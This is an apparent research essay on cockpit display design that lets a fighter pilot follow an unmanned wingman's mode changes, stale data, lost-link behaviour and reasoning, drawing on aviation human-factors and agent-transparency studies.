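The take-off example comes from Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), which explains why modes are hard to follow. The pilot asks for some changes, but others happen because the aircraft has reached a target or because the software is protecting it from an unsafe input. The table adds a wingman example for each kind of change.

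| Cause of the change | In the 737-300 | On the northern-area patrol |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's own order | The pilot selects a new mode | The pilot sends the wingman to another area |
| A planned condition | The aircraft levels off at its target altitude | Fuel reaches the return limit |
| A protective limit | The climb is too steep, so the autopilot changes mode to keep a safe speed | The wingman breaks off to avoid another aircraft |
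| Somebody else | The other pilot pulls on the control column and overrides the climb mode | Another controller gives the wingman a new task |

Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. At several points the experimenters asked the pilot which mode codes would appear next.

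The twenty pilots could operate the system well enough but often couldn't predict what it would do by itself. Fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than fourteen had trouble abandoning the take-off at 40 knots and predicting the mode codes during the take-off roll. Most also had trouble saying when the go-around mode, which climbs the aircraft away from an abandoned landing, would arm.

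These figures don't measure how often mode confusion happens on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods built the trip around problems they had already found in a survey and in training sessions, and because predicting a code is harder than reading one. Still, pilots who can't predict a change are likely to be surprised when it happens, which researchers call an automation surprise.

### Where airline pilots look

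A pilot can also miss a change that is on the screen. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an eye-tracking study of this problem by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. Three times per flight, the experimenters made the annunciator show a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice. The eye tracker recorded where each pilot looked, and a test afterwards measured how well they understood the automation.

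Sarter, Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens published the results in 2007. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode codes. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself.

A pilot can also look directly at an indication without taking in what it means. Mumaw and Billman cite this study as evidence of that in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. One of the changes they mention is an autothrottle that switches to HOLD and stops managing the airspeed. A pilot may read "HOLD" and assume that the autothrottle is holding the speed.

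A second pilot helps less than expected because both pilots may look less at the same display. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, compared where both pilots looked with the autopilot off and on. With it on, average time on the navigation display rose from 18 to 52.5 seconds for the flying pilot and from 36.4 to 50.5 seconds for the monitoring pilot. Both spent less time on the main flight display.

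### Mumaw's interpreter display

Designers can replace codes that pilots misread. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 2000) reports that in 2000 Mark Walmsley of the Royal Australian Air Force redrew the Airbus A320's annunciator with pictures instead of letters and numbers, and polled pilots on whether they found it easier to follow.

*Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) reviews earlier redesigns and finds that a handful reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Manufacturers left their cockpits much as they were because a new interface costs money to certify and to train for. It can also end the common type rating that lets a pilot qualified on one version of an aircraft fly another. Mumaw therefore proposes an "interpreter" screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It leaves the annunciator unchanged and shows in simple graphics what the autopilot is doing and what it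 will do next.

Mumaw describes the evaluation of this display as initial. He also worked on a simulator study of a related idea, a display called "Automation Does What?". *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) compares that display with a cockpit modelled on the 787's.

The idea suits an unmanned wingman. Instead of a code such as "CAP 2", the pilot's tablet could show "Patrolling planned box", followed by "Leaves for base at 400 kg of fuel, about 14:50". The second line does the job of an armed mode and also gives the condition that will trigger the change and its expected time. That should help the pilot monitor the wingman, because pilots look for changes they expect and would have a reason to check the tablet at about 14:50. In his 2000 talk, Mumaw called this knowledge-driven monitoring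 and considered it critical to staying aware of automation.

Older drone displays showed only part of this information. *AVCS Simulator Test Plan and Design Guide* (Shelden, 2005) lists what the ground station of the Altair, a relative of the MQ-9, could show its pilot. The station could show the heading the aircraft was going to take but not the altitude or speed, so the pilot could foresee a turn but not a descent.

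Cost is less of an obstacle to changing a tablet that squadrons are only now starting to use than to changing an established cockpit. Translating each supplier's modes into shared terms is harder, because one program's "return" mode may take the shortest route home while another's avoids known missile sites.

### A change the pilot cannot feel

Airline pilots who miss a mode code on the annunciator may still notice that something has happened. When the autopilot starts a descent, they may feel the nose drop and hear the engines go quiet, and in many Boeing cockpits the thrust levers move. A fighter pilot feels nothing when the wingman turns, and may be too far away to see it. A fighter pilot in a fight also has less time to look at a mode strip than an airline pilot does. For both reasons, the results from airliners are probably optimistic for fighter pilots.

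However, a missed change usually does less immediate harm with a wingman than with an airliner. An airliner that descends in the wrong mode near the ground can kill everyone aboard within a minute, while a wingman that leaves its patrol early mostly loses time and coverage. The exceptions are a wingman close enough to collide with the fighter, one about to attack, and one whose protection the pilot is relying on.

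### Which changes deserve an alert

An alert should interrupt the pilot when the wingman makes an unexpected change that affects a decision the pilot has to make before the next routine look at the display. If the wingman leaves at 14:50 as planned, a change on the screen without an alert is enough. If it leaves at 14:35, the pilot needs an alert, because nobody will be watching the area for the next fifteen minutes. The pilot also needs an alert if the wingman's radar fails, because the lack of reports could otherwise be taken to mean that the radar had found nothing.

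A change to a mode in which the wingman may fire weapons should trigger an alert even if the pilot ordered it, because a mistake could have such serious consequences.

The alert should name the new task and, if possible, the cause. A pilot who reads "Left patrol, avoiding traffic" can judge whether to act, but one who reads only "Mode change" must first check the tablet, which takes several more seconds.

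Suppose a display announces every change of task or mode, and a pilot has four wingmen that each make one every two minutes, counting small changes such as starting a new leg. The pilot would get 120 alerts an hour. If each took three seconds of the pilot's attention, they would take six minutes in total. If only six of the alerts called for any action, the pilot would probably start to ignore them all.

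Some of this noise is easy to remove. A wingman that swerves around another aircraft and resumes its patrol ten seconds later has changed mode twice, but the pilot may not need to know about either change. The software can report a harmless change only if it lasts more than a few seconds. It should report a change immediately if the wingman is close to the fighter or about to fire.

Another approach is to alert pilots only to what they have missed. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich built a system that does this by using eye tracking to estimate what the pilot is aware of. In *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting*, ten certified pilots flew a simulator once with these alerts and once without. The method's weakness follows from Mumaw and Billman's point about looking. A pilot who looked at a new mode without understanding it would get no alert, and one who had learned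 of the change by radio would get an unnecessary one. It would be safer to use gaze only to hold back minor alerts, and to sound serious ones regardless.

Even well-chosen alerts are a backup. *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, 2019) calls alerting the last line of defence, for when the pilot's own attention has failed. A display that relies on alerts for everything does nothing to help the pilot notice a change before an alert is needed.

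### Eight seconds and two kilometres

All of this depends on the wingman's reports arriving promptly. If a wingman is flying at 250 metres a second (about 485 knots) and its last position report is eight seconds old, the symbol on the pilot's map may be two kilometres from the wingman's actual position.

The radio signal's travel time accounts for little of this delay. Even a trip up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and back down takes only about a quarter of a second, in which the wingman flies some 60 metres. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the wingman's turn to transmit, for a lost message to be repeated, or for jamming to stop.

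The software has to count the data's age from the moment the wingman took the measurement. If the fighter instead time-stamps each report on arrival, a report that spent seven seconds in a queue appears new. The two aircraft's clocks also have to agree, and satellite navigation normally provides the shared time.

When a wingman's reported position is old, the display can estimate its current position by moving the symbol forward along the last known course. This estimate is accurate if the wingman flies straight. The table shows the errors if the wingman instead begins a steady turn at 60 degrees of bank just after its last report.

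| Age of report | Error of the old position if the wingman flew straight | Error of the old position if it turned | Error of a straight-line prediction if it turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2 km | 2 km | 0.5 km |
| 30 seconds | 7.5 km | 6.3 km | 6.8 km |
| 60 seconds | 15 km | 6.6 km | 18.9 km |

After eight seconds, a straight-line prediction is clearly better than leaving the symbol where it was, even for a wingman that turned. After a minute, the prediction is far worse for that wingman, because a turning aircraft stays in the same area while its predicted position keeps moving away. Straight-line prediction therefore suits patrols badly, since they consist largely of turning round and coming back.

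A better prediction uses the wingman's task as well as its course. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes a system that NASA tested with pilots in a simulator. The system calculates and draws an airliner's path for the next five minutes, based on what the automation is doing and is set to do next. The same method would turn the wingman's symbol at the end of each lap. The prediction is right only while the wingman keeps to its task, and at 250 metres a second the wingman flies 75 kilometres in five minutes.

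### Four ways to show that data is old

The simplest way is to print the data's age beside the symbol, as in "8 s". This is exact, but the pilot has to read it and multiply by the speed to know how far the wingman may have moved. With several wingmen, the map fills up with small numbers that change every second.

A fading symbol grows paler as its last report ages, so the pilot can tell at a glance which wingmen haven't reported recently. But the pilot can't judge from the shade whether a report is ten or twenty seconds old, and a symbol that fades out completely removes the pilot's last information about the aircraft. Sarter and Woods included a similar failure in their simulated flight. If a 737-300 loses the radio beam that guides its descent while more than 1,500 feet above the ground, the related indications vanish from the main display while the aircraft keeps descending. The only warning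 flag is on a standby instrument. A missing symbol is easy to overlook, so fading should stop while the symbol is still plainly visible.

A growing circle can show where the wingman might be since its last report. Its radius is the wingman's top speed multiplied by the age of the report, so at 250 metres a second it reaches 2 kilometres after eight seconds and 15 kilometres after a minute. The circle helps the pilot avoid a collision, because the pilot can stay out of it. But at first it overstates the uncertainty, because a jet can't reverse on the spot. After eight seconds, a jet that has kept its speed and banked no more than 60 degrees must be in a strip about a kilometre wide, well ahead of its last position. Drawing that strip instead would leave most of the map clear. After a minute the wingman could be almost anywhere in the circle, which by then covers some 700 square kilometres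 and may hide much of what the pilot wants to see.

The last option is to show the predicted position, which is the most convenient for the pilot but also the most dangerous if it looks like a measured one. The display can distinguish the two by using a hollow symbol for the predicted position and a solid one for the last reported position, joined by a thin line. The line grows as the report ages, so the pilot can roughly judge the delay without reading a number.

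The experimental evidence for choosing among these is indirect. Finger and Bisantz's tests of degraded icons give some support to fading, although the icons didn't represent the age of information. A reasonable design would use the hollow symbol for the first half-minute or so, add the strip or circle when another aircraft is near, and print the age only once it passes a limit that matters to the pilot.

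The location of the warning also matters. Shelden describes an Altair station that shows the map on one display and the status of the data link on another, so an operator looking at the map would have to check a different screen to learn whether the map was still live.

If the wingman burns 20 kg of fuel a minute, the fighter's software can subtract 20 kg for each minute since the last report and will usually be close. A mode changes all at once, so the last report is either correct or completely wrong. If a wingman changes mode at random, on average every ten minutes, a mode reported eight seconds ago has about a 1% chance of being out of date. After one minute the chance is about 10%, and after five minutes it is nearly 40%. The display can't sensibly show an estimated mode, so it should show the last reported mode and the time of that report.

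### What the wingman does when it hears nothing

A lost link can itself cause a wingman to change mode. Before take-off, planners load instructions for what it should do if this happens, such as carry on, climb for better reception, go to a meeting point or fly home. The PX4 drone autopilot, for example, lets its owner choose whether a drone that loses its data link will hold its position, return or land.

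How a wingman should respond to a lost link depends on what the enemy is likely to do. If it flies home immediately, an enemy can force it to leave by jamming the link. If it carries on indefinitely, it may keep following orders the pilot wants to withdraw. One compromise is to end any permission to attack as soon as the link drops, but have the wingman continue its patrol for, say, five minutes and fly home if the link is still down.

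The pilot should be able to work out from these instructions what the wingman is doing, but needs to know when the wingman started following them. That time is hard to determine because a link can fail in only one direction.

| Fighter to wingman | Wingman to fighter | What the wingman does | What the pilot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Carries on and still accepts orders | Nothing |
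| Fails | Works | Starts counting its five minutes | Normal reports, which can include a warning that the wingman receives nothing |
| Fails | Fails | Starts counting its five minutes | Nothing |

The pilot cannot tell the first case from the last. Suppose each aircraft sends a message every second, and each of the wingman's messages includes the time of the latest message it received from the fighter. The last message to reach the fighter left the wingman at 14:20:06 and confirmed one that the fighter sent at 14:20:05. The wingman will not leave for lack of contact before 14:25:05, but it may stay much longer because it may still be receiving the fighter's messages.

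The pilot can work out when the wingman will leave if the fighter stops sending too. If the fighter stops at 14:20:16, ten seconds after the last report, the wingman's five minutes must have begun by then. The wingman will leave between 14:25:05 and 14:25:16, and the pilot knows this without hearing from it. Computer networks use a similar method, called a lease, in which a permission expires unless somebody renews it. The drawback is that the wingman goes home even if it could still have received orders. A pilot who would rather keep it on patrol can let the fighter continue sending, but will then not know whether the wingman has left.

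### Drawing an aircraft that nobody can hear

While the wingman is out of contact, the display should keep showing its last confirmed position and task, with the time they were confirmed. It can also show a hollow symbol, labelled "expected", moving along the pre-agreed route, and the time of the next expected change, such as "Leaves for base 14:25". From these the pilot can tell, for example, when the area will be uncovered and where the wingman might reappear.

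The forecast relies on the fighter's copy of the instructions matching the wingman's. If the pilot changed the meeting point just before the link failed and got no reply, the wingman may be heading for either the old point or the new one. The display should then draw both routes, just as it shows both tasks after an unanswered order.

Planners can reduce the danger of collision by reserving an altitude band for a wingman that has lost its link. The pilot can then fly safely through the circle of the wingman's possible positions at another altitude, however large the circle grows, as long as the wingman's altimeter and software are working.

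A wingman can go silent without losing its link, because pilots may order it to stop transmitting so that the enemy can't locate it. In that case the display should show when the next report is due, for example "Silent until 14:40", and raise an alert only if that time passes without a report. Otherwise the pilot would get a false alert each time the wingman went silent as ordered.

### Comparing tasks when contact returns

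When the link comes back, the two aircraft may have different records of events. Suppose the wingman accepted order 17, to patrol the northern area. While the link was down, the pilot sent order 18, to rejoin the fighter, and got no reply. When contact returns at 14:27, the wingman is on its way home.

The wingman should first send its current position, fuel and faults, then the number of the last order it accepted and the rule it is now following. Here those are order 17 and "flying home, no contact for five minutes". The fighter's software compares this with its own list of orders and finds that order 18 never arrived. It should show the pilot the difference and offer the choice of resending order 18, returning the wingman to its patrol, or letting it continue home. It shouldn't resend the order automatically, because the reason for it may no longer apply.

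Until the pilot answers, the wingman should usually keep doing what it is doing. If it went back to its patrol whenever the link returned and headed home whenever the link had been down too long, a poor link could keep it flying back and forth until it ran low on fuel. Requiring ten seconds or so of steady contact before the comparison starts would prevent some of these reversals.

The wingman may also have stored reports that it could not send. An aircraft detected at 14:22 and reported at 14:27 could by then be 75 kilometres away, if it flies as fast as the wingman. The map has to show the contact as of the time it was detected and mark it as old. Otherwise the pilot may turn towards an aircraft that has already left.

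## How much of the wingman's reasoning to show

An alert that reads "Left patrol, avoiding traffic" tells the pilot what the wingman did and why. A designer could also show more of the software's reasoning on the tablet, such as the routes it compared, how it weighed fuel against coverage, or a height it ruled out because of cloud. But every extra line takes time to read, and a line that makes a bad decision look sensible can do harm.

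Suppose the wingman is patrolling the airspace north of the pilot, as ordered, when it receives a report of a missile site at the area's north edge. It moves its patrol ten miles south to stay out of range, which leaves part of the area unwatched. The pilot sees that the patrol no longer matches the order and has to decide whether to allow the change.

### The SAT model, level by level

The US Army Research Laboratory's SAT model, described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), sorts what a machine can show its operator into three levels. The right-hand column shows each level applied to the moved patrol.

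| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Moving patrol 10 miles south" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Missile site reported at north edge" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Covers about 70% of area, 25 minutes left, give or take 3" |

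A pilot reading four words a second needs a little over one second to read the first line and nearly six to read all three. If four wingmen each made a change like this in the same minute, the pilot would spend 23 seconds of that minute reading everything.

The three levels resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but they describe the display rather than the pilot's mind. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues say this need not be true of a display, and that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. A pilot who mainly wants to know how much of the area is still being watched could therefore skip the second line.

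That would be a mistake if the pilot had information the wingman lacked. Suppose another flight destroyed the missile site ten minutes ago, and the pilot heard about it by radio but the wingman never received the update. The first and third lines would look reasonable, and only the second would show that the wingman is avoiding a threat that no longer exists.

The missile site also matters to the pilot because it can shoot at the fighter, so it belongs on the map as a threat whether or not the wingman's explanation includes it. Part of what designers call reasoning is information about the world, and the pilot may need it even when the wingman's decision is of no interest.

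The model also draws on work by John Lee and Katrina See, who argued that people base their trust in a machine on its purpose, its process and its performance. Performance includes where the machine tends to fail. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the operator of an unmanned vehicle should know that it is unreliable in certain terrain. Similarly, a pilot might need to know that the wingman's radar often misses low aircraft over hills. None of the three example lines includes this.

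### Why more trust is the wrong goal

A good display should make an operator trust an unreliable machine less, so Chen and colleagues reject judging an explanation by whether it increases the pilot's trust in the wingman. They classify what the operator does with a machine's advice according to whether the advice was right.

| The advice is | The operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
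| Right | Overrides it or changes it for the worse | Disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with something better | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another mistake | Error |

An explanation helps if it increases both proper use and proper disuse. A merely persuasive one increases proper use and misuse together, and an overall score can hide the difference. Suppose a machine is right five times out of eight, and a pilot who can't tell its good proposals from its bad ones accepts 80% of them. If rejecting a bad proposal counts as correct, the pilot is right 57.5% of the time. If a more persuasive display leads the pilot to accept 90%, the score rises to 60%, even though the pilot is no better at spotting bad proposals and accepts more of them.

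The effect grows as the machine improves. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, the same change in the pilot's behaviour lifts the score from 79% to 89%. An experiment on transparency should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately, and include enough wrong advice to make the second result reliable.

### Two plans, and an agent that is wrong three times in eight

The best-known experiment that supports showing more reasoning included plenty of wrong advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants play an operator in charge of several kinds of unmanned vehicle ("UxV"). For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as the alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

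The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions, because of outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Always taking its first choice would therefore have given the right answer 62.5% of the time.

As the agent became more transparent, participants performed better, trusted it more and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response time did not increase. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which better decisions took more effort and time.

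The benefit of showing an agent's reasons probably depends largely on why the agent erred. When outside information causes the error, as with the destroyed missile site, an operator who sees the reasons can compare them with what the commander wants and notice what is missing. The second line is useful there because the pilot can check it. An error caused by a faulty sensor would be harder to catch, since the agent's reasons would look complete.

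The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. The participants' better performance suggests that they were not simply deferring to the agent, but trust that rises with the amount of text on the screen could become a problem in a longer mission.

The experiment is most relevant to choices like the one in the German fighter-cockpit design, where the pilot compares plan A with plan B after a missile system appears. It is less relevant to a wingman on routine patrol, because the participants knew that each mission required a decision, whereas on patrol the pilot first has to notice that there is something to decide.

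The high error rate also makes explanations look like better value than they would be with a dependable wingman. Suppose reading a reason takes three seconds and raises the share of wrong proposals that the pilot rejects from 60% to 80%. If three proposals in eight are wrong, the pilot prevents one mistake for every 40 seconds of reading. If one in a hundred is wrong, preventing a mistake takes 25 minutes of reading. That may still be worthwhile before an attack, but hardly for a patrol that has shifted a few miles. (The rejection rates are invented, and people tend to become worse at catching errors as errors become rarer, so the real cost could be higher.)

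### When a further detail made people less careful

In research on automation, complacency means accepting what a machine does without checking it properly. In two experiments by the psychologist Julia Wright, showing operators the machine's reasons sometimes reduced complacency, as one would expect, since reasons give the operator something to check. Adding still more information undid the benefit.

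In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of which were wrong. The screen had seven windows: a map, messages from the agent, messages from a commander and four camera views. Participants also had to look for targets, so they could not give all their attention to the route.

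Each participant had one of three levels of access to the agent's reasoning: no reasons, some reasons, or those reasons plus information that turned out to be ambiguous. In the first of the two experiments, map icons marked possible events only on the convoy's current route. In the second, they also marked possible events on the alternative route.

| | Map covers the current route only | Map covers both routes |
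|---|---|---|
| Some reasoning, compared with none | Less complacency | Little effect on complacency |
| Ambiguous information added | More complacency, worse performance and poorly calibrated trust | More complacency, with worse performance and faster decisions |
| Workload | No increase from showing reasoning | No overall increase, and less mental demand |
| Looking for targets | Apparently better with reasoning | No better with reasoning |

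The first experiment supports showing the agent's reasons to people who have little other information. Participants could not see what lay on the alternative route, so the agent's account was their main evidence about it. In the second experiment, they could look at the map themselves. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which reports the same experiments, concludes that individual differences may matter more than access to the agent's reasoning when people have that information.

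When the map showed both routes, participants also rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whatever it told them about its reasoning. Seeing the situation for themselves seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the agent. For a fighter cockpit, this suggests that designers should put the threats on the map before working on the wingman's explanations.

The harm came from information that participants could not use to settle the question. Suppose the tablet adds a time to the second line, making it read "Missile site reported at north edge, 13:50", and it is now 14:20. The time is accurate and relevant, but some missile systems can be packed up and moved within half an hour. The pilot can't tell whether the site is still there, and may decide that the wingman must have allowed for the possibility that it has moved. The faster decisions in Wright's second experiment fit that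 account, because people trying to work through the extra information should have taken longer.

A display should still show the age of its data. A line such as "Site not confirmed for 30 minutes; wingman assumes it is still there" takes longer to read, but it shows the pilot what the wingman has assumed and therefore what to correct. Wright recommends caution about how much reasoning to show and what to include, but her results don't count against a short reason that the pilot can check. Complacency appeared both when the agent gave no reasons and when it gave so much information that its reasoning became ambiguous.

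### Experiments where the extra levels made no difference

Other studies found no clear gain from higher levels of transparency. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested a display for a small robotic vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. One group saw the vehicle's current status. A second also saw map regions that would help or hinder the vehicle, and a third saw all of this plus its projected status and the uncertainty.

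The 45 participants, college students with an average age of 21, watched a vehicle icon follow a set path and answered questions about what it was doing. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose over the session only in the second group, which saw status and reasons but no projections.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about fifteen people. The experiment could then reliably detect only a very large effect, so it can't rule out that the extra levels helped a little. The researchers conclude in the abstract that such displays have the potential to improve soldiers' situation awareness, which is more than these awareness scores can support. The participants also had nothing to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether reasons lead to better decisions. The task was also very different from working in a fighter cockpit, and the researchers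 set up a camera in case someone began to fall asleep.

Research on automated driving has found similar results. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, followed simulated rides of 30 to 45 seconds. Any explanation improved their situation awareness compared with none, but results did not clearly differ between explanations written to support one, two or three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

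The researchers suggest the rides may have been too short and the setting too unrealistic for differences to appear. Participants also had no other task, so they could watch the whole ride, whereas a fighter pilot looks at the wingman for only a second. Even so, the first explanation may bring most of the benefit, and the second and third may add much less.

### The wording of a reason

The usefulness of an explanation depends on its type as well as its length. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey, describes a comparison in which people found causal explanations the least satisfying. Explanations of the machine's intention raised trust the most, and a mixture of types led to the best understanding. For the moved patrol, a causal explanation would be "missile site reported" and an intentional one would be "staying out of missile range". The display can show both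 in one short line.

In the medical decision aids covered by the same survey, counterfactual explanations were easier to understand than explanations of which factors the software had weighed, and less likely to cause excessive trust. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision. A wingman's might be "Would cover the whole area if the missile site were gone." A pilot who knows that the site is gone can see at once which fact to correct. A list of factors and weights would also include the missile site, but the pilot would have to work out how it affected the decision.

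A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" It can be short because it leaves out everything the two options have in common. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested such explanations with people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system, which proposed manoeuvres for them to accept. The participants generally found the explanations effective, especially for comparing a proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload, although one participant thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. A pilot would have the least time to read in a busy scene with several possible manoeuvres, so it matters whether the added workload outweighs any gain in reaction time.

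Fuller explanations may be most useful when the evidence is unclear. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed faults in a spacecraft with the help of an AI agent. They did much worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the more advanced explanations helped particularly in those cases. Wright's result seems to be the opposite, probably because the extra detail in that study gave people another open question, while here it helped them choose between possible causes. A designer could check each proposed line of text by asking pilots what they would do differently after reading it.

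Large reviews can't settle how much of the wingman's reasoning to show in a cockpit. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanations, with an average of 285 participants each. Some found that explanations increased trust and reliance on the machine. Others found no gain in trust, or found that explanations slowed people down or added to their mental load, particularly when people got several types of explanation at once. Conversational AI was among the systems these papers studied most, and a person chatting with a computer can usually take a few more seconds to read than a pilot can.

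An experiment reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that people who considered an agent more explainable also trusted it more and scored better. The participants read a short scenario, received the agent's explanation and chose one of four answers. After each question they saw the correct answer and their running score, which makes it much easier to learn when to believe an agent. But a fighter pilot may not find out until the debriefing, if at all, whether the wingman was right to move its patrol.

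In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) study types of explanation in a more lifelike setting, a simulator where the situation keeps changing. They measure performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately. This matters because people may not prefer the explanation that helps them most.

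### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because their participants had different information. Showing reasons helped in Wright's first experiment, where participants could not see the alternative route, but did little in the second, where they could. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants had outside information they could use to check the agent. Reasons therefore seem most useful when the person and the machine each have information the other lacks. This will often be true of a pilot and a wingman in different parts of the sky, but less often if they share the same map.

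The studies also differ in how often the machine was wrong. The agent in the two-plan experiment was wrong three times in eight, which is enough to keep anyone alert. An experiment in which the machine makes no errors can measure only whether people like the explanations. A wingman good enough for squadron service should be wrong much less often than the two-plan agent, so pilots will usually find they didn't need to read its reasons, and will learn to skip them.

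None of the experiments described here put participants under the time pressure of a fighter pilot manoeuvring hard while reading a tablet. Wright's participants had targets to look for, people in the driving study had nothing else to do, and the students watching the robotic vehicle could get drowsy. Even if reasons added no workload in those conditions, they could still add to a pilot's. The pilot may have no attention to spare, so each second spent reading the tablet would be taken from watching for enemy aircraft.

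Showing the wingman's reasons also clutters the display. A reason printed beside the wingman's symbol can cover another aircraft on the display, as the pop-up panel did in the Munich design. A reason in a separate window gives the pilot another place to look. Most transparency experiments give each kind of information its own space on a large monitor, so they are unlikely to show the effects of clutter.

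Using students may also distort the results, though the direction is unclear. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. According to earlier research cited there, experienced users tend to start with less trust and demand clearer explanations. Pilots might therefore benefit more than students from seeing a wingman's reasons, because they know enough to check them. But they might also need the reasons less, because they can guess why a wingman would turn away from a missile site.

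### The case for showing intent only

An intent-only display shows what the machine will do but not why. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, propose one for Mallard, an experimental program that plans how to keep airliners apart. During normal work, the controller would see each aircraft's proposed path and the points along it where Mallard plans to issue instructions. The display would also show instructions ready for review, along with any conflicts and a suggested solution to each.

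A second display, mainly for training and review, would show the reasons. It links each conflict to the type Mallard assigned it, the strategy Mallard chose and the resulting change of plan. A controller can run the sequence backwards and forwards to see how one decision led to the next. Kent and colleagues argue that this much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine operations, but they keep it available for controllers who want to query a decision.

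The argument seems even stronger for a fighter pilot. In one of the paper's examples, the conflict is about thirteen minutes away. If designers want to spare the reasons from a controller who has that much time, they should hesitate to show them to a pilot who has a few seconds.

But Mallard's behaviour is probably easier to anticipate than a wingman's. It works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes, and it picks from a ranked list of familiar manoeuvres. When two aircraft meet head-on at the same level, it first tries moving both to a parallel lane, then having one descend. A controller who knows the list can often infer the reason from the manoeuvre. When a wingman moves its patrol south, the cause could be a missile site, a weak radar, low fuel or a misread order. The right response depends on the cause, as it does when a wingman returns early, and the pilot can't tell the cause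 from the intent alone.

Mallard's decisions are also easier to explain, because they come from written rules that the display can trace. A wingman flown by a neural network may have no such record, which makes it harder to know whether a displayed reason is the actual reason for a decision.

There is little evidence so far for Mallard's displays. Working controllers and instructors have gone through its logic in example scenarios and found it broadly similar to their own, but no one has properly tested either display with controllers. The design is a sensible proposal from people who know the job, but the evidence doesn't show that controllers who see only the intent make decisions as good as those who see the reasons.

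Moving the reasons to briefings and debriefings also means the pilot doesn't have to read them in flight. A pilot who has reviewed the wingman's decisions after landing will recognise similar ones later, as long as the wingman keeps behaving the same way. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of AI systems that learn and change, and that training time may be limited. It expects a greater need for displays that make a system's reasoning clear. Squadrons could face this problem whenever their wingmen receive new software, so each update should come with examples of what the wingman now does differently and why.

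### Reasons on request

A middle course is to show the wingman's intent and give the reason only when the pilot asks. The pilot might tap the wingman's symbol or say "Why south?" and get the answer "Missile site reported at north edge." The software can use the question to identify the contrast to explain, in this case why south rather than another direction.

People under pressure may seldom ask for explanations. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes experts who worked with a software agent on ethically difficult decisions, under three divisions of the work. They opened the agent's explanations only occasionally, mainly, they said, for lack of time, so although all of them called the explanations useful, they meant mostly in retrospect. Under one arrangement the agent decided so fast that all the experts felt overwhelmed, and they said they had learned more by watching it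 than by reading its explanations.

When the experts did ask, it was usually because the agent disagreed with their own first decision. This is a good use of a pilot's time, since disagreement is a sign that one of the two has made a mistake. The main weakness of the method is that pilots won't ask about a mistake they share or haven't noticed. If pilot and wingman both take a Humvee for a tank, the pilot won't ask why the wingman plans to attack it. A pilot who hasn't noticed that the wingman is flying to the wrong northern area has no reason to ask about that either.

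The software can't detect the pilot's doubts, but it can show a short reason, without being asked, whenever it detects that it is departing from the order. For an attack, where a mistake shared by the pilot and the software would be worst, the display can always show the evidence that the target is hostile. The table shows one way to divide the information on this principle.

| Situation | Shown without asking | Shown on request |
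|---|---|---|
| The patrol is going as ordered | Task, area and next planned change | How the wingman chose its pattern |
| The wingman departs from the order | The new action and a short reason | What would change its decision |
| The pilot must choose between plans | The main differences between them | The full comparison |
| An attack awaits approval | The target and the evidence that it is hostile | Sensor images and the alternatives |
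| After landing | The decisions that departed from orders | The full history of decisions |

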